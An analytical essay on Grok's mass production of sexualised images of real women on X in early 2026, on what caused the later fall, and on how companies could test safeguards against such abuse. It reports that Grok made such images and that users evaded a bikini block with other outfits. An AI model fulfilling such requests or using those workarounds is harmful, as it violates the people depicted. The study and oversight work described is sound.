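Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X, where users can ask it to alter a photo and it posts the result in public. Outsiders can therefore count abusive images, which is rarely possible with AI. Demand for such images surged on 31 December 2025, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from that day to 8 January, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine days. They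 estimated that at least 41 percent were sexualised images of women.

The campaign group AI Forensics took its own samples. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Grok's images showed people in minimal attire between 25 December and 1 January, and fewer than 10 percent on 13 and 14 January. Many things happened in between:

| Date in January 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
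| 2 | French authorities open an investigation |
| 3 | Musk says that people who use Grok to make illegal content will face consequences |
| 5 | AI Forensics publishes its first analysis |
| 8 or 9 | X limits Grok's image generation to paying users |
| 12 | The British regulator Ofcom opens an investigation, and Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok |
| 14 | California's attorney general opens an investigation, and X announces a block on editing real people into revealing clothing |

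The drop from 53 percent to under 10 is far too large to be due to sampling error. But *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that X announced its most relevant safeguard on 14 January. The share had already fallen by then, so either X had changed Grok before the announcement, as AI Forensics suspects, or something else caused most of the fall.

One possible explanation for the fall is the limit to paying users, who made 22 percent of the images before it and virtually all of them afterwards. For this alone to explain the fall, fewer than 10 percent of paying users' images would have had to show minimal attire all along, compared with at least 65 percent of everyone else's (0.22 × 10 + 0.78 × 65 ≈ 53). That would be a surprisingly large gap. Anyone with the earlier sample could check for it by comparing the images that paying users requested with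 the rest.

Legal threats and bad publicity may also have put people off, and some users had probably grown bored with the two-week-old fad. We can conclude that together these causes reduced the abusive share of public images by at least four fifths. The number of abusive images must have fallen even more than their share, because Conger and colleagues report that the paid-only rule greatly reduced the total number of images. We can't reliably divide this fall among the causes using the published figures.

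X's logs could narrow down the cause, because the number of abusive images is the number of requests multiplied by the share that Grok fulfils. If people had stopped asking, the likely causes would be the threats, the publicity, the charge or boredom. If they were still asking but Grok was refusing, changes to Grok would explain the fall. Outsiders could attempt the same calculation, since requests to Grok's account on X are public too.

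The abuse continued after January. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, studied about 50,000 conversations from 19 February to 27 March in which Grok produced an image. In about 3 percent, a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had made it. This figure can't be compared with the earlier 53 percent, because it counts only explicit requests that a human reader confirmed, while the earlier figure counts anyone in minimal attire. Another 1,436 conversations had images that were no longer available, perhaps because X had deleted them. Even if all of these were abusive, the share would be under 6 percent.

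Users also seem to have found ways round the block. Conger and colleagues found that Grok soon ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. In the later sample, only 5 percent of the abusive conversations included a specific request for swimwear, while 54 percent included a request for a sexualised outfit of any kind, from bikinis to bunny costumes. Other users may have moved to Grok's separate app, which Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports was still open to non-paying users. Nobody outside the company can count the images made there in private, so the fall on X does not measure the fall in total harm.

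The nine most active users accounted for a fifth of the remaining abuse that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, or about 34 cases each. This would make an experiment harder, because the result could depend on how those nine happened to be split between the groups. If harms clustered like this, a company would need at least eight times as many accounts to detect the same fall as it would without clustering. It could count abusive users instead of abusive images, but then someone who makes 34 images would count the same as someone who makes one.

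The next step with a known date is a European Union ban on AI tools that undress people in images, which took effect the week Vergnolle (2026) wrote *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. The ban applies across the Union at once, so researchers will have to compare Europe with other places. If companies respond by blocking such images worldwide, that comparison will show no effect even if the ban works.

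### Withholding protection

X could not have justified leaving a random tenth of its users able to make sexualised images of children to get a better estimate. The same objection applies, less strongly, to any experiment that withholds a safeguard that may work. Such experiments also raise a problem of consent that drug trials mostly do not. A patient can agree to the risk of receiving a placebo, but the victims of fraud or fake nude images are usually not the account holders, and nobody can ask for their consent in advance.

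The harm caused by withholding a safeguard depends on the experiment's design. Suppose a company with 100 million accounts releases a safeguard that halves harms from 10 to 5 per million accounts a month, and withholds it from a random group for a month. The company needs about 3.2 million accounts in that group to detect the effect. It should expect 32 harms there, 16 of which the safeguard would have prevented. Allowing 16 minor harms may be acceptable to learn whether a safeguard works, especially if it also blocks many legitimate requests, but allowing 16 deaths is not. A company should limit such experiments to safeguards whose benefit is in real doubt, and set a rule in advance for stopping early if the withheld group does clearly worse.

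Sometimes a company can't protect everyone at once. If a new monitoring system depends on human reviewers who can handle only a tenth of accounts each month, most users have to wait, and a lottery is at least as fair as any other way to choose who goes first. Oregon allocated its limited Medicaid places by lottery, and researchers learned a great deal from it without making anyone wait longer. This argument for a lottery fails if the company is holding back capacity it already has. It is weaker if the company knows which accounts are most dangerous, because reviewing those first might prevent more harm. The company could then review those accounts at once and use the lottery for the rest.

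A company can also log what a safeguard would have blocked without letting it act. This works well for catching false alarms before release, since reviewers can see which legitimate requests the safeguard would have stopped. But a company that delivers an answer its classifier marked as dangerous is knowingly passing on something that may be harmful, which is arguably worse than not having checked.

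A company can avoid this by keeping every safeguard on and logging each one's result, even on requests that another has already stopped. If the input classifier blocks a request, the company can still generate the model's answer in isolation, run the output classifier on it and delete it. The log then shows which requests only one safeguard would have caught, and nobody loses any protection. The company still needs an experiment to learn what a user would have done next if the request had gone through, or whether anyone would have come to harm.

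### Attackers who change groups

An attacker with several accounts may discover that only some of them have the safeguard, and switch to the others. Suppose two equal groups of accounts would each cause 100 harms, and a safeguard in one group blocks half of them. If half of the blocked attackers then succeed with accounts in the other group, the group with the safeguard will cause 50 harms and the other will cause 125. The safeguard will seem to reduce harm by 60 percent, although it would reduce harm by 50 percent if every account had it and blocked attackers gave up.

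A small withheld group can distort the result more, because attackers can move into it from a much larger group. In the example with 100 million accounts, the safeguard blocks about 484 harms a month. If 5 percent of those happen through withheld accounts instead, monthly harms in the withheld group rise from 32 to 56, and the safeguard's apparent effect rises from 50 to about 70 percent. The experiment also causes more harm than the company planned.

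To make it harder for attackers to switch groups, the company can keep the assignment secret, include only accounts that existed before the experiment, and put accounts that share a payment card or device in the same group. It can also assign whole organisations or regions, but this requires a larger experiment because people in one region tend to resemble each other. Harm in the withheld group should stay near its earlier level, so a jump just after the release would suggest that attackers were moving into it. All of these precautions are difficult for a company that offers a free trial to anyone with an email address.

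### What outsiders can check

People outside the company usually have to trust its account of the experiment. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, says that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into sexualised AI images. Fontana and colleagues got their data by visiting Grok's public replies with ten accounts created for the purpose, which works only for public conversations. Vergnolle notes that X has published three annual reports on the risks of its service, as European law requires, and that none assessed Grok.

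Meta gave researchers much more access. The lead academics on its election studies took no money from the company and had the final say over what they wrote, but the project's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". UTS points out that 12 of the 30 researchers on the newest paper are current or former Meta employees, and that every measurement came from the company's own systems.

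An outside evaluator could verify a good deal without reading users' conversations. Before the release, the company would give the evaluator its plan, its definition of harm and a fixed list of coded account numbers. The evaluator would then assign the accounts to groups using a number nobody could have predicted, such as the next national lottery draw, so the company could not put its safest users in the protected group. Afterwards, the evaluator would receive the harms recorded for each group and a dated list of every change to the stack.

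The company could still fail to record some harms, by accident or on purpose. The evaluator could test this by creating accounts in both groups, making harmless requests that should trigger an alert, and checking whether those requests appear in the logs. Victims' reports to police and hotlines provide another check, if investigators can trace a harm to an account and ask the evaluator which group that account was in.
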